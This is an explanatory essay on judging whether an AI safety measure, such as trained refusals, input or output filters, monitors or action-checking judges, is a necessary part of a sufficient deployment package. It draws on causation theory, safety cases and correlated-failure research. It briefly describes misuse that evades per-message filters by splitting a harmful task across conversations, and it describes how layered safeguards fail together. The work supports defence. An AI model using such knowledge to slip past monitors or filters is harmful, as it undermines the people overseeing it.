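# How to test whether a safety measure is a necessary part of a sufficient package for safe AI deployment

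## What a necessary part of a sufficient package is

Companies that offer large language models to the public rarely rely on only one protection against harm. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter user inputs and model outputs, monitor for suspicious patterns of use, and pay people to attack the system before its release. A *measure* here means anything done to make a deployment safer or to show that it is safe. A *package* is the full set of measures in force for one deployment, including their settings and order. We can ask whether a package keeps a risk low enough, and also which of its measures it could do without. The second question matters because measures cost money, use computing power, and block some legitimate requests, and a rule that requires the wrong measure adds little safety.

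Common safety measures include *trained refusals*, which developers instill by rewarding answers that human raters approve of and by training the model against known attacks. An *input filter* checks a request before the model answers it, and an *output filter* checks the answer before the user sees it. *Monitors* look for signs of misuse across a user's conversations, or of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Access controls* limit who may use the system, for example through identity checks. *Data curation* removes dangerous material from the text that the model learns from. A *sandbox* keeps an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering, from acting directly on the outside world. In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make the system do harm so that its developer finds the flaws before others do.

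None of these measures is enough alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from taking even well-known, overtly harmful actions. One initiative crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Filters substantially reduce accidental harm and misuse, but they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them.

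### Defence in depth

The standard response is to combine measures, which safety engineers call *defence in depth*. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and the report's 2026 edition both contain a version of this picture for AI. The 2026 edition also draws a comparison to infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut the risk of infection substantially.

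The rival approach is to find one technique so dependable that no other is needed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls this the unitary model of AI safety and argues that no known technique is guaranteed to be safe enough, since even a failure probability of 0.01 is far too high where a single failure could be catastrophic. Practitioners sometimes stop at one layer anyway. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) introduces the term *donut* for a single layer of defence mistaken for a complete one. More safety training for the same model reduces that layer's weaknesses without adding a second layer, and the paper calls the result a donut with sprinkles.

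Published work gives two incompatible accounts of what a single layer contributes to a package. In the first, layers are redundant. The 2026 safety report describes them as independent safeguards, so that if one fails the others can still prevent harm. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of ways to protect models whose weights anyone can download, also describes safeguards as redundant. Taken literally, this means that no single layer is necessary, because the rest are sufficient without it. In the second account, layers are complementary. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) treats the protections around an AI agent as parts of one strategy and warns designers against choosing between them, because each covers a kind of failure that the others miss. In that case every layer is necessary. A real package may include some measures that back each other up and others that stand alone,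 but an engineer can't use the Swiss cheese model to determine which are which.

Measurement can show how much a measure adds to a package, and the answer may depend on the kind of attack. *Deep Ignorance* combined training-data filtering with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it turns to harmful content. Adding circuit-breaking to filtering made models robust against attacks that prime them with worked examples, but it helped slightly at best against tampering, where an attacker alters the model itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and results of this kind are still scarce relative to the advice.

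### The house fire

A condition is *necessary* for a result if the result never comes about without it, and *sufficient* if the result always comes about with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Penelope, who remembers giving a lecture. She can remember the lecture only if it is in the past, so its being in the past is necessary for the memory. It is not sufficient, since people forget lectures. Her remembering is sufficient for us to infer that the lecture is in the past.

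Most causes of interest are neither necessary nor sufficient. The philosopher J. L. Mackie illustrated this in *Causes and Conditions* (1965) with a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short-circuit. The experts know that the short-circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could have set the same house alight. They also know that it was not sufficient, because there would have been no fire without inflammable material nearby, or with an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. They mean that the short-circuit was part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, and that the rest of the set would not have produced the fire without it. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, which stands for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

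Let S be the short-circuit, X the other members of its set, P the fire, and Y all the other ways the fire could have started. Then S is an INUS condition of P if "(S and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither S nor X is sufficient alone. Mackie requires the set to be *minimal*, which means it has no redundant members. Without that requirement, the colour of the curtains would count as part of the cause.

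Two clarifications that Mackie added matter more for safety packages than the acronym INUS does. First, an INUS condition may belong to every minimal sufficient set, in which case it is necessary for the result, though this is not the standard case. Second, it may be replaceable, because some other factor K might combine with X, the rest of the set, to form a set that is also sufficient. "Necessary" in the acronym therefore means only that the set is no longer sufficient if this member is removed and nothing replaces it.

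Lawyers developed a closely related idea for assigning blame. Courts usually ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. Richard Wright and Ingeborg Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, discuss a case where this test fails, in which two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and destroy it. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so the test counts neither as a cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a solution in 1959, and Wright developed it in 1985 as the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were actually present and together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. Each fire passes this test because it was a necessary part of a sufficient set that also included the dry fuel and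 the wind.

Wright and Puppe distinguish three strengths of necessity. A condition is strictly necessary if the result never occurs without it. It is strongly necessary if the result would not have occurred without it in the circumstances of the case, which is what courts ask. It is weakly necessary if it completes at least one sufficient set. Their example of weak necessity is a committee in which three members vote yes when two votes would carry the motion. Each vote was weakly necessary because it forms a sufficient pair with one of the others, but none was strongly necessary because the motion would have carried without it.

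Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, find the test better than the courts' but-for question in some contexts, but object that it presupposes a deterministic world and has trouble when one cause takes effect before another can (the first fire burns the house down before the second arrives). The test is also less settled among lawyers than Wright suggests. Wright says in the abstract of a 2023 paper, reproduced on the site Private Law Theory, that academics generally accept the test and that the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly use it. Yet Wright and Puppe list a 2014 US Supreme Court decision, *Burrage v. United States*, among those that insisted on the old but-for question.

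### From causes of harm to causes of safety

Mackie and Wright were explaining harms, whereas a safety measure is meant to prevent one. Mackie's account still applies, because one of the conditions in his set is the absence of a sprinkler. If a fire starts whenever any one of several sets of conditions is complete, preventing fire means removing at least one condition from every set. A sprinkler above the faulty wiring does this for the first set but does nothing about an oil stove at the other end of the house. In the notation above, harm occurs if "(S and X) or Y" holds and is avoided if "(not S or not X) and not Y" holds. The "or" between the routes to harm has become an "and", so safety tends to take a package of measures because any route left open is enough for a disaster.

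Suppose each measure either blocks a route completely or leaves it open. A measure is then necessary if it blocks some route that no other available measure blocks. If other measures together block all its routes, they can replace it. The 2026 safety report gives an example of a route that may be hard to block. A user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations, first how to reach the ignition switch of an old car, then which wires must touch. A filter that reads one message at a time has little to flag. A monitor that follows the user across conversations has all the questions to work with, although this form of misuse remains difficult to detect. Two single-message filters, however good, would block the same routes as each other and leave this one open.

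Real measures block routes only partially, and real packages let some attempts through, so sufficiency has to be defined in terms of rates. A *sufficient package* keeps a stated risk below a stated threshold in a stated setting. This answers the worry about determinism for packages, because the claim is only that the share of successful attempts stays below the threshold, not that the package stops every attempt. The worry about which cause acted first returns when someone asks what stopped, or failed to stop, a particular attempt. A fire investigator cannot burn the house again without the short-circuit, but a developer testing the package as a whole can switch a measure off and repeat the test.

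A *minimal sufficient package* is a sufficient package that stops being sufficient when any one of its measures is removed. With that in hand, the single word "necessary" comes apart into claims that people often confuse:

- A measure is *needed within a package* if removing it makes that particular package insufficient. This corresponds to strong necessity, the courts' but-for question.
- A measure is *indispensable* if it belongs to every sufficient package that one can build from the measures available. This is strict necessity, relative to a list of options.
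- A measure is *replaceable* if it is needed within some sufficient package but absent from another. It passes Wright's weak test and fails the strict one.

A measure can be necessary within a company's current package and still be replaceable, just as a car won't start without its battery but would start with another one. Conversely, a measure that the current package could lose without harm may be necessary in a package with fewer measures.

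### An invented example

The following case is invented, including all its numbers. A company runs a chatbot and has three safety measures available: trained refusals (A), an output filter (B) and an input filter (C). Testers make 1,000 misuse attempts against each combination of measures and count the harmful completions, which are answers that give the attacker what they wanted. The company considers a package sufficient if it yields fewer than 10 harmful completions. With no measures, 400 attempts produce harmful completions. The remaining 600 fail anyway, for instance because the model does not know the answer.

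| Measures in force (invented example) | Harmful completions per 1,000 misuse attempts | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | No | |
| A (trained refusals) | 80 | No | |
| B (output filter) | 20 | No | |
| C (input filter) | 24 | No | |
| A + B | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| A + C | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| B + C | 15 | No | |
| A + B + C | 6 | Yes | No |

Individually, the output filter removes 95% of the harmful completions, the input filter 94%, and the trained refusals 80%. A manager who has to save money and keeps only the two best performers will choose the two filters (B + C), which is the only pair that fails.

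The minimal sufficient packages are A + B and A + C. Both include trained refusals (A), which are therefore indispensable even though they look weakest alone. The input and output filters can replace each other, even though the output filter looks strongest alone. Using the input filter instead of the output filter allows one more harmful completion per 1,000. In Mackie's terms, all three measures are INUS conditions of the company's staying under its threshold. A is the rarer kind that appears in every minimal sufficient set, while B and C are alternatives to each other, like K and the short-circuit.

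The measure that is weakest on its own can matter most in a package, because its contribution depends on how many of the attempts that the other measures let through it stops. In this invented case, the output filter alone lets through 20 attempts. Adding the input filter stops 5 of those, while adding the trained refusals, the weakest measure on its own, stops 12. The input filter adds less because the two filters tend to miss the same attempts, a pattern known as correlated failure.

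Within the full package, A + B + C, only A is needed. Removing A raises the figure from 6 to 15, which is over the threshold, while removing B raises it only to 9 and removing C only to 8. The company still cannot drop both filters, since refusals alone give 80. The spare filter is not a waste of money, because if one filter breaks down overnight, the package remains sufficient until someone repairs it. This is the redundancy that advocates of defence in depth have in mind, but it covers only the filters. If an update to the model weakened its refusals badly enough, the company would be over its threshold even with both filters working perfectly. So *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* is right that A and each filter complement one another, but wrong about B and C, between which a designer could choose. The survey advises against choosing because each layer deals with a different failure mode.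 The advice holds for measures that do so, but a designer has to find out whether two given measures do.

All these verdicts depend on the threshold. If the threshold rose from 10 to 16, any two of the three measures in the invented example would be sufficient and none would be indispensable, as in Wright and Puppe's committee. The verdicts also depend on the list of options. If the company could vet its users strictly enough to bring B + C under 10, trained refusals would become replaceable even though they hadn't changed.

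### "Necessary but not sufficient"

Red-teaming is usually described as necessary but not sufficient. Calling it "not sufficient" is reasonable, since the 2026 safety report warns that a red team may overlook whole classes of risk and that finding nothing does not show the risk is low. But no measure in the invented table is sufficient either, so this does little to distinguish red-teaming from the others.

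The first half of the phrase is incomplete. In the invented example, "the output filter is necessary but not sufficient" is true if the package is A + B and false if the package is A + B + C. It is also false as a claim about every package the company could build. The phrase is true of trained refusals on all three readings. "Necessary but not sufficient" can therefore describe either a measure the company could replace next week or one it has no substitute for, and a reader can't tell which is meant until someone names the package.

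Red-teaming raises two further complications. First, it is an evidence-supplying measure, so it affects safety only through what the developer repairs or declines to release as a result. Second, red-teaming exercises vary, and according to the same report, the outcome can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model has access to. Someone who says that red-teaming is necessary might mean that this developer, with these filters, would have missed its threshold without the repairs that followed a particular two-week exercise by outside experts. That is a claim about being needed within a package, and one could look for evidence of it. Or they might mean that no developer could reach any acceptable threshold by any other route, such as staged release to a few vetted users with close monitoring. The second claim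 is far stronger, and evidence for the first does little to support it.

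## Writing down the claim to be tested

To test whether a measure is necessary, the tester must specify six things: the harm and its threshold, the threat model, the deployment setting and period, the exact package with its settings, the alternatives that count as available, and what "without the measure" means. Changing any one of them can change whether the measure counts as necessary, even if the measure itself works the same way.

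### Six things to fix

**The harm and its threshold.** A looser threshold can leave no measure indispensable, as the invented example showed, and a stricter one can make a measure indispensable. If the company required fewer than 9 harmful completions per 1,000 misuse attempts instead of fewer than 10, trained refusals with the input filter (A + C) would fail with 9, while trained refusals with the output filter (A + B) would still pass with 8. The output filter (B) would then be indispensable.

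Many real thresholds are too vague for this kind of reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, discusses a threshold at which a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to cause severe harm with a bioweapon. Someone has to decide how large an increase is meaningful, and which weapons count, before anyone can test against that threshold.

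The unit also matters, because the same failure rate gives different figures per misuse attempt and per request. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the assurance of safety-critical computer systems, hold the severity of a harm fixed and limit its frequency. Their 2024 paper, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, associates weak assurance with failure rates of about one in 1,000 and strong assurance, the kind airliners need, with about one in a billion. The invented company's rate of 10 harmful completions per 1,000 misuse attempts is higher than both. But if only one request in 10,000 is a misuse attempt, that rate equals one harmful completion per million requests, which falls between them.

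**The threat model** describes who attacks, with what skill and through what kind of access. Shah and colleagues list three routes. An attacker can send requests through the ordinary interface, use a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train the model further) to weaken its protections, or steal the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and run a private copy. An output filter on the company's servers may be needed against an attacker who uses the ordinary interface, but it adds nothing against one who steals the weights, because that attacker runs the copy without the filter.

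**The setting and the period.** Suppose the invented company allowed fewer than 10 harmful completions over a whole deployment and expected 1,500 misuse attempts a year. In the first eight months it would face 1,000 attempts, so the figures in the earlier table would apply and it could drop either filter from the full package. Over a full year it would expect 13.5 harmful completions with A + C, 12 with A + B and 9 with all three, so every measure would be indispensable. Because forecasts of use are uncertain, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse (2025)* uses an upper bound for an attacker's useful queries per day.

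A verdict can also go out of date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. After an update, a test of the old model's refusals no longer describes the current package.

**The package and its settings.** The full package can do without the output filter only while A + C stays under the threshold. Suppose the company loosens the input filter because it has been blocking too many chemistry students, and A + C now yields 14, which is no longer under the threshold. The output filter has become necessary, even though it hasn't changed.

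**The available alternatives.** If the input filter is too slow for the product, nothing can replace the output filter. A developer can also list alternatives that aren't available. Shah and colleagues write that removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether would be ideal but has so far proved technically elusive. A developer who counted such removal as available could declare almost any other measure replaceable.

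**The meaning of "without".** The tester has to say what, if anything, replaces the output filter when it is removed. Removing it from A + B gives 80 harmful completions if nothing replaces it and 9 if the input filter does. Both results describe the chatbot "without the output filter", but they lead to opposite verdicts on whether the filter is necessary. The tester also has to say whether attackers know the filter is gone and can change their tactics, and how to switch it off, since different methods can give different results.

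### The safety case

A safety case is the natural place to record these choices. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, and AI developers have begun to adopt the practice. A safety case starts with a *top claim* about the whole system. This is broken into *sub-claims*, and those are broken down further if necessary, until each can be supported by evidence such as test results. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows a claim to state a probability and allows some claims to be marked as assumptions. The threshold can therefore go into the top claim, and the threat model among the assumptions.

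In a very small safety case for the invented package A + B, the top claim might be that the package yields fewer than 10 harmful completions per 1,000 misuse attempts. Two sub-claims would support it, that trained refusals let through at most 80 of the 1,000 attempts and that the output filter stops at least 72 of those 80. The evidence would be the testers' logs.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three kinds, which are easy to picture for the output filter:

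- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a later test in which the filter stopped only 60 of the 80.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The testers might have taken their attacks from the same collection that the filter's developers trained it on.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The logs may be accurate, but if every test attack was a single message, they reveal little about attackers who spread a task over several conversations.

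Developers are poorly suited to finding such objections because they want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people inside the company who did not build the case attack it first, followed by outsiders. *Assurance 2.0 (2020)*, the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's method, suggests a more drastic exercise: writing a *countercase*, which argues that the top claim is false.

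### Do the sub-claims entail the claim above them?

Bloomfield and Rushby require that the sub-claims, taken together, entail the claim above them. This is stricter than the standard for most everyday arguments, where the reasons only need to strongly support the conclusion. Rushby explains why in *Indefeasible Assurance*. If all the sub-claims could be true and the claim above them false, the argument has a defeater. Evidence can be imperfect, as long as it is weighty enough for the author to treat the claim directly above it as true.

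Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical claim that a developer will detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim rests on three sub-claims: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within one day after that. These limits add up to seven days, but staff might wait over a weekend between steps, so the argument also needs a *side-claim* that each step begins as soon as the last one ends. Writing down the side-claim lets a reviewer check whether it is true.

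The short argument for A + B has similar gaps. Subtracting 72 from 80 leaves 8, but the top claim follows only if the filter checks every answer and real attackers resemble the testers. The safety case should include both conditions as side-claims. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, an unresolved defeater against either one would also leave the top claim unsupported.

A sound argument may still rest on uncertain beliefs, so Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify their confidence in the seven-day claim. For illustration, they assigned the three sub-claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% based on the evidence, and added further doubts for the side-claims. Multiplying all the probabilities gave a confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from one, gave zero. Reaching 95% would require a probability of about 99.3% for each of the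 seven components in this fragment (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and a full safety case has many more components.

These figures are better for comparing two versions of an argument than for deciding whether to deploy, and Bloomfield and Rushby give little weight to the absolute values. Practitioners are more sceptical. In an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2026) has since proposed a new method that accounts for how much the sub-claims depend on one another.

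### Striking out a measure on paper

Once the argument is explicit, a developer can run a first test of whether a measure is necessary using the argument alone. The developer removes the sub-claim about that measure, along with anything else that assumes the measure is in place, and checks whether what remains still entails the top claim. If it doesn't, the argument depends on the measure. Otherwise, the measure isn't essential to the argument, and its evidence may be there only "just in case", a habit that *Assurance 2.0* criticises for producing verbose cases.

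If we remove the output filter from the case for A + B, the only sub-claim left is that refusals let through at most 80 attempts, and the top claim no longer follows.

Suppose the company then deploys all three measures. It could keep its existing argument, assuming that an extra filter does no harm, and the strike-out test would again show that the argument depends on the output filter. Or it could argue that refusals let through at most 80 attempts and the input filter stops at least 71 of them, leaving 9. This second argument doesn't include the output filter, so striking that filter out changes nothing. Both arguments are sound and concern the same deployment, in which the company could remove the output filter and stay under its threshold. So the strike-out test shows what role a measure has in a particular argument, which can vary between arguments, and an experiment is needed to find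 out what role the measure has in the deployment itself.

An author can bring the two closer by writing redundancy into the argument, claiming that refusals let through at most 80 attempts and that at least one of the two filters stops 71 or more of those. The top claim then survives the loss of either filter but fails if both are lost, which is how the invented package behaves. But the two methods Barrett and colleagues used to calculate confidence cannot represent "at least one". They treat every sub-claim as required, so every measure in such an argument will look necessary. They can also give a lower confidence figure when a company adds a layer of defence that makes the package safer. With 95% confidence in each of two independent sub-claims, multiplication gives about 90%. Adding a third measure, with a sub-claim of the same quality, lowers the figure to about 86%. Barrett and colleagues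 acknowledge that more thorough cases tend to score lower, and they mention other methods, such as Bayesian networks, that can represent alternatives.

A well-written argument can still be wrong about the system. If the output filter stopped working last week, the sub-claim about it is false, but striking out that sub-claim still makes the argument fail, so the filter looks necessary. The opposite mistake, leaving out a measure that matters, is harder to spot. For example, the model's supplier may have been running its own filter when the testers measured the refusals. The figure of 80 would then depend partly on a measure missing from the safety case, and striking out sub-claims would not reveal it.

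The paper test is still worth doing first because it takes little effort. It can reveal a measure that the company pays for but whose contribution it can't explain, and it identifies the sub-claims that most need evidence. Software may be able to do part of the test. SRI International, the research institute where Rushby works, describes a tool called Clarissa that can use a language model to translate claims into logical form and then check them for consistency and completeness. In principle, a developer could repeat such a check with one sub-claim removed.

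### Arguing for sufficiency first

In Google DeepMind's plan for misuse, Shah and colleagues propose that a developer first write a detailed argument that its mitigations (their word for measures) together reduce a risk to an acceptable level. The developer then picks out the argument's key assumptions, such as that classifiers detect when a user is seeking information about the formulation step of biological weapons. A red team looks for cases where an assumption fails. If it finds some, the developer either decides that the argument is still adequate or works to fix the weakness.

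That last decision resembles the strike-out test, except that the red team has given the developer a reason to doubt the sub-claim. If the case for safety remains adequate without relying on the classifier, the argument did not need it. If the case fails, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that misses some attacks may still stop most of them, and a few successful attacks on a measure do not show what would happen without it.

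Shah and colleagues would also give the red team advantages to make up for the greater effort real attackers might make. The team could have full knowledge of the mitigations, or the developer could loosen the mitigations' settings. This is sensible when testing whether the package is sufficient, but it can mislead when testing whether a measure is necessary. In the invented example, loosening the input filter made the output filter look necessary within the full package, although it was not necessary at the normal settings.

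The same Google DeepMind plan uses "necessary" in a second sense. It uses evaluations of dangerous capabilities to establish whether mitigations are necessary, and red-teaming to establish whether they are sufficient. Mitigations are necessary in this sense if the model could cause the harm without any of them. In the invented example, the 400 harmful completions in the row "None" are above the threshold, so the company needs some package. Red-teaming the full package checks the 6 in the bottom row against the threshold. Neither test shows whether the company needs the output filter, since that depends on the rows in between.

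The proposal is a research agenda, and it describes methods for turning stress-test results into a number that settles a deployment decision as underdeveloped. Its order of work is still useful for testing a single measure. A measure can be a necessary part of a sufficient package only if the package is sufficient, so the argument for sufficiency has to come first.

### A claim sheet for the output filter

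The following sheet, the company and its figures are invented. In this example, the company has deployed A + B and has the input filter (C) in reserve.

| Item | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Measure | Output filter (B) |
| Claim | B is needed within A + B: the package meets the threshold with B and misses it without B |
| Harm and threshold | Answers that give an attacker what they wanted; fewer than 10 per 1,000 misuse attempts |
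| Threat model | Members of the public using the chat interface, free to try any published way around refusals; no access to fine-tuning or to the model's weights |
| Setting and period | Public chatbot in English; three months from release, ending early if anyone changes the model or the filter |
| Package and settings | Refusals of the current model version, followed by an output filter that reads each complete answer and blocks those scoring 0.7 or more for harm on a scale from 0 to 1 |
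| Available alternatives | Input filter (C), built and tested. Not available: identity checks, removal of dangerous knowledge from the model |
| Meaning of "without B" | Filter off and nothing in its place; refusals unchanged; attackers know and may adapt |
| Sub-claim in the safety case | Of the 80 attempts at most that refusals let through, B stops at least 72 |
| Side-claims | B checks every answer; test attacks resemble real ones |
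| Open defeater | Every test attack was a single message, but users can spread a task over several conversations |
| Results that would refute the claim | Fewer than 10 harmful completions with B off, or 10 or more with B on |
| Figures so far | 8 with B on; 80 with B off; 9 with C in place of B |
| Provisional verdict | Needed within A + B, and replaceable by C; both depend on the open defeater |

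## Why results for single measures cannot be multiplied

The figures on the claim sheet came from testing measures in combination, which takes more work as the list grows, since ten measures can form 1,023 packages. A *solo test*, which examines one measure with the others absent or ignored, takes much less work, but multiplying the failure rates from solo tests does not reliably give the failure rate of a package. If one filter misses one attack in ten and another misses one in twenty, the pair will miss one in 200 only if their misses are independent.

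Multiplying the failure rates is correct if the two filters fail independently, meaning that an attack that gets past the first is no more likely than any other to get past the second. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single technique. Testing each technique alone would give the same ten results in both cases.

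### The joint failure rate

The dangerous cases in the invented example are the 400 misuse attempts that succeed when no measures are in force. The *joint failure rate* of a set of measures is the share of these cases that every measure in the set lets through. Alone, trained refusals (A) let through 20% of the 400 cases, the output filter (B) 5% and the input filter (C) 6%. Multiplying the rates for A and B gives a predicted joint failure rate of 20% × 5% = 1%, or 4 cases.

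| Package (invented example) | Harmful completions predicted by multiplying | Harmful completions measured | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 4 | 8 | 0.11 |
| A + C | 4.8 | 9 | 0.11 |
| B + C | 1.2 | 15 | 0.67 |
| A + B + C | 0.24 | 6 | |

The predictions are too low for every package, and they rank the two filters (B + C) as the best pair, although it is the only pair that fails. If they were right, any two of the three measures would be sufficient, and trained refusals would be replaceable instead of indispensable.

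An exact identity connects the solo rates to the joint rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply it to protections around language models:

joint rate = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two measures, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their failures. To calculate φ, a tester runs both measures on the same dangerous cases, records a 1 for each case a measure lets through and a 0 for each case it stops, and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of results. If the failures are independent, φ is 0 and the second term disappears, leaving only the product of the failure rates. φ is positive if the measures fail on the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent, and negative if they do so less often.

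For the two filters in the invented example, the product is 0.003 and the second term is 0.67 × 0.052, or about 0.035. The joint rate is therefore about 0.0375, which is 15 of the 400 cases. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which multiplication leaves out. Even a correlation of 0.11, between refusals and the output filter, doubles the rate predicted by multiplication, because the product of two low failure rates is so small that a slight overlap can add as much again.

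Values of φ for different pairs of measures are not directly comparable, because φ can reach 1 only if both measures in a pair have the same failure rate. Refusals miss 80 cases and the output filter misses 20, so the output filter catches at least 60 of the cases that refusals miss. The highest possible φ for that pair is therefore 0.46, and the actual value is about a quarter of that. For the two filters, the maximum is 0.91, and the actual value is nearly three-quarters of that.

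Without φ, solo rates give only a range for the joint rate. The joint rate can't be higher than the lower of the two failure rates, and with rates this low it could be zero. The range is 0 to 20 harmful completions for both A + B and B + C, and the threshold of 10 lies in the middle. The company therefore couldn't learn which of these packages is sufficient from any amount of solo testing. If one measure is under the threshold by itself, however, a package that adds a second measure is also sufficient, as long as the two don't interfere with each other.

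Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second measure can still be useful despite a positive correlation. It helps if it stops anything the first lets through, as the input filter does when the invented company adds it to the output filter.

### Why separately built measures fail together

Software engineers had this problem before AI developers did. To make critical programs more reliable, some proposed *multiversion programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. One might expect teams that never communicate to make independent mistakes.

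*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows that separately written programs don't fail independently when some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The failure rate of one program is the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ², so their joint failure rate is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the joint failure rate is higher than the product of the two programs' failure rates, even if the teams shared nothing.

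Suppose that 360 of the 400 dangerous attempts in the invented example are plainly worded and 40 are disguised. Two companies build filters without any contact, and each filter misses 1% of the plain attempts and 41% of the disguised ones. Each filter misses 5% overall, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected one attempt that gets past both. The correct expected number is 6.8, nearly all of them disguised.

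In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification for a missile-defence problem, and the experimenters ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight versions failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have overlapped far less, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

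Using different methods to build programs can reduce shared failures more than using different teams. *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs that teams develop in deliberately different ways, so that an input may be hard for one method and easy for another. The extra term is then the covariance between the two kinds of difficulty, which can be small or negative. For safety measures, this suggests combining protections that work by different mechanisms, because a second filter of the same kind is likely to do poorly on the same cases, even if a different team builds it.

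For hardware, reliability engineers often correct for shared causes with the *beta factor*, which appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicates. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100 demands and the beta factor is 10%. Two such sensors will both fail about once in 1,000 demands (0.1 × 0.01), whereas multiplying their individual failure rates gives once in 10,000. Adding a third identical sensor would not prevent these shared failures.

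*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two examples of shared causes that could make AI safety measures fail together. A model that judges answers may come from the same family as the model it judges, so the same input fools both. Or an input filter and an output filter may both fail to parse Telugu written in Latin letters. Failure rates measured in English would then be a poor guide to failure rates in an Indian deployment. The book gives no measurements of either effect.

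### Rules and model judges on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among *gates*, protections that check each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before it takes effect. One gate was a layer of 174 rules, each of which looks for a particular pattern in the action's text. The other four were *judges*, language models that read the action and give a verdict. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

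Yang compared the gates' verdicts on 1,119 actions with labels for whether each action required a block, a warning or neither. Only the 560 actions labelled for blocking could be missed. Gates could also return "review", which refers the action to a human. Yang therefore reported every result under both lenient scoring, which counts "review" as a catch, and strict scoring, which counts it as a miss.

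Under lenient scoring, the rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and Opus and Haiku each missed 10.5%. Multiplying the rates for the rules and Opus gives an expected 1.4% of actions missed by both, close to the actual 1.3% (7 of 560). For Haiku and Opus, multiplying gives 1.1%, but the actual figure was 5.2% (29 of 560), almost five times as high.

To compare packages, Yang converts each joint failure rate into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

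n = ln(joint rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the solo failure rates, which for two measures is the square root of their product. n is the number of independent layers, each failing at rate g, that would produce the observed joint rate. Two measures with independent failures give n = 2. For Haiku and Opus, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer.

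The value of n is lowest when every case that gets past the better measure also gets past the other. The joint rate then equals the better measure's failure rate, and n equals a *floor* of ln(lowest solo rate) / ln(g). The floor is 1 if the solo rates are equal and rises as they move apart. In the invented example, A + B has an n of 1.70 and a floor of 1.30, so it is 57% of the way from complete overlap to independence (n = 2). B + C has an n of 1.13 and a floor of 1.03, so it is 10% of the way.

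| Gates (Yang, strict scoring) | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges (six pairs) | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 | 0.33 to 0.60 |
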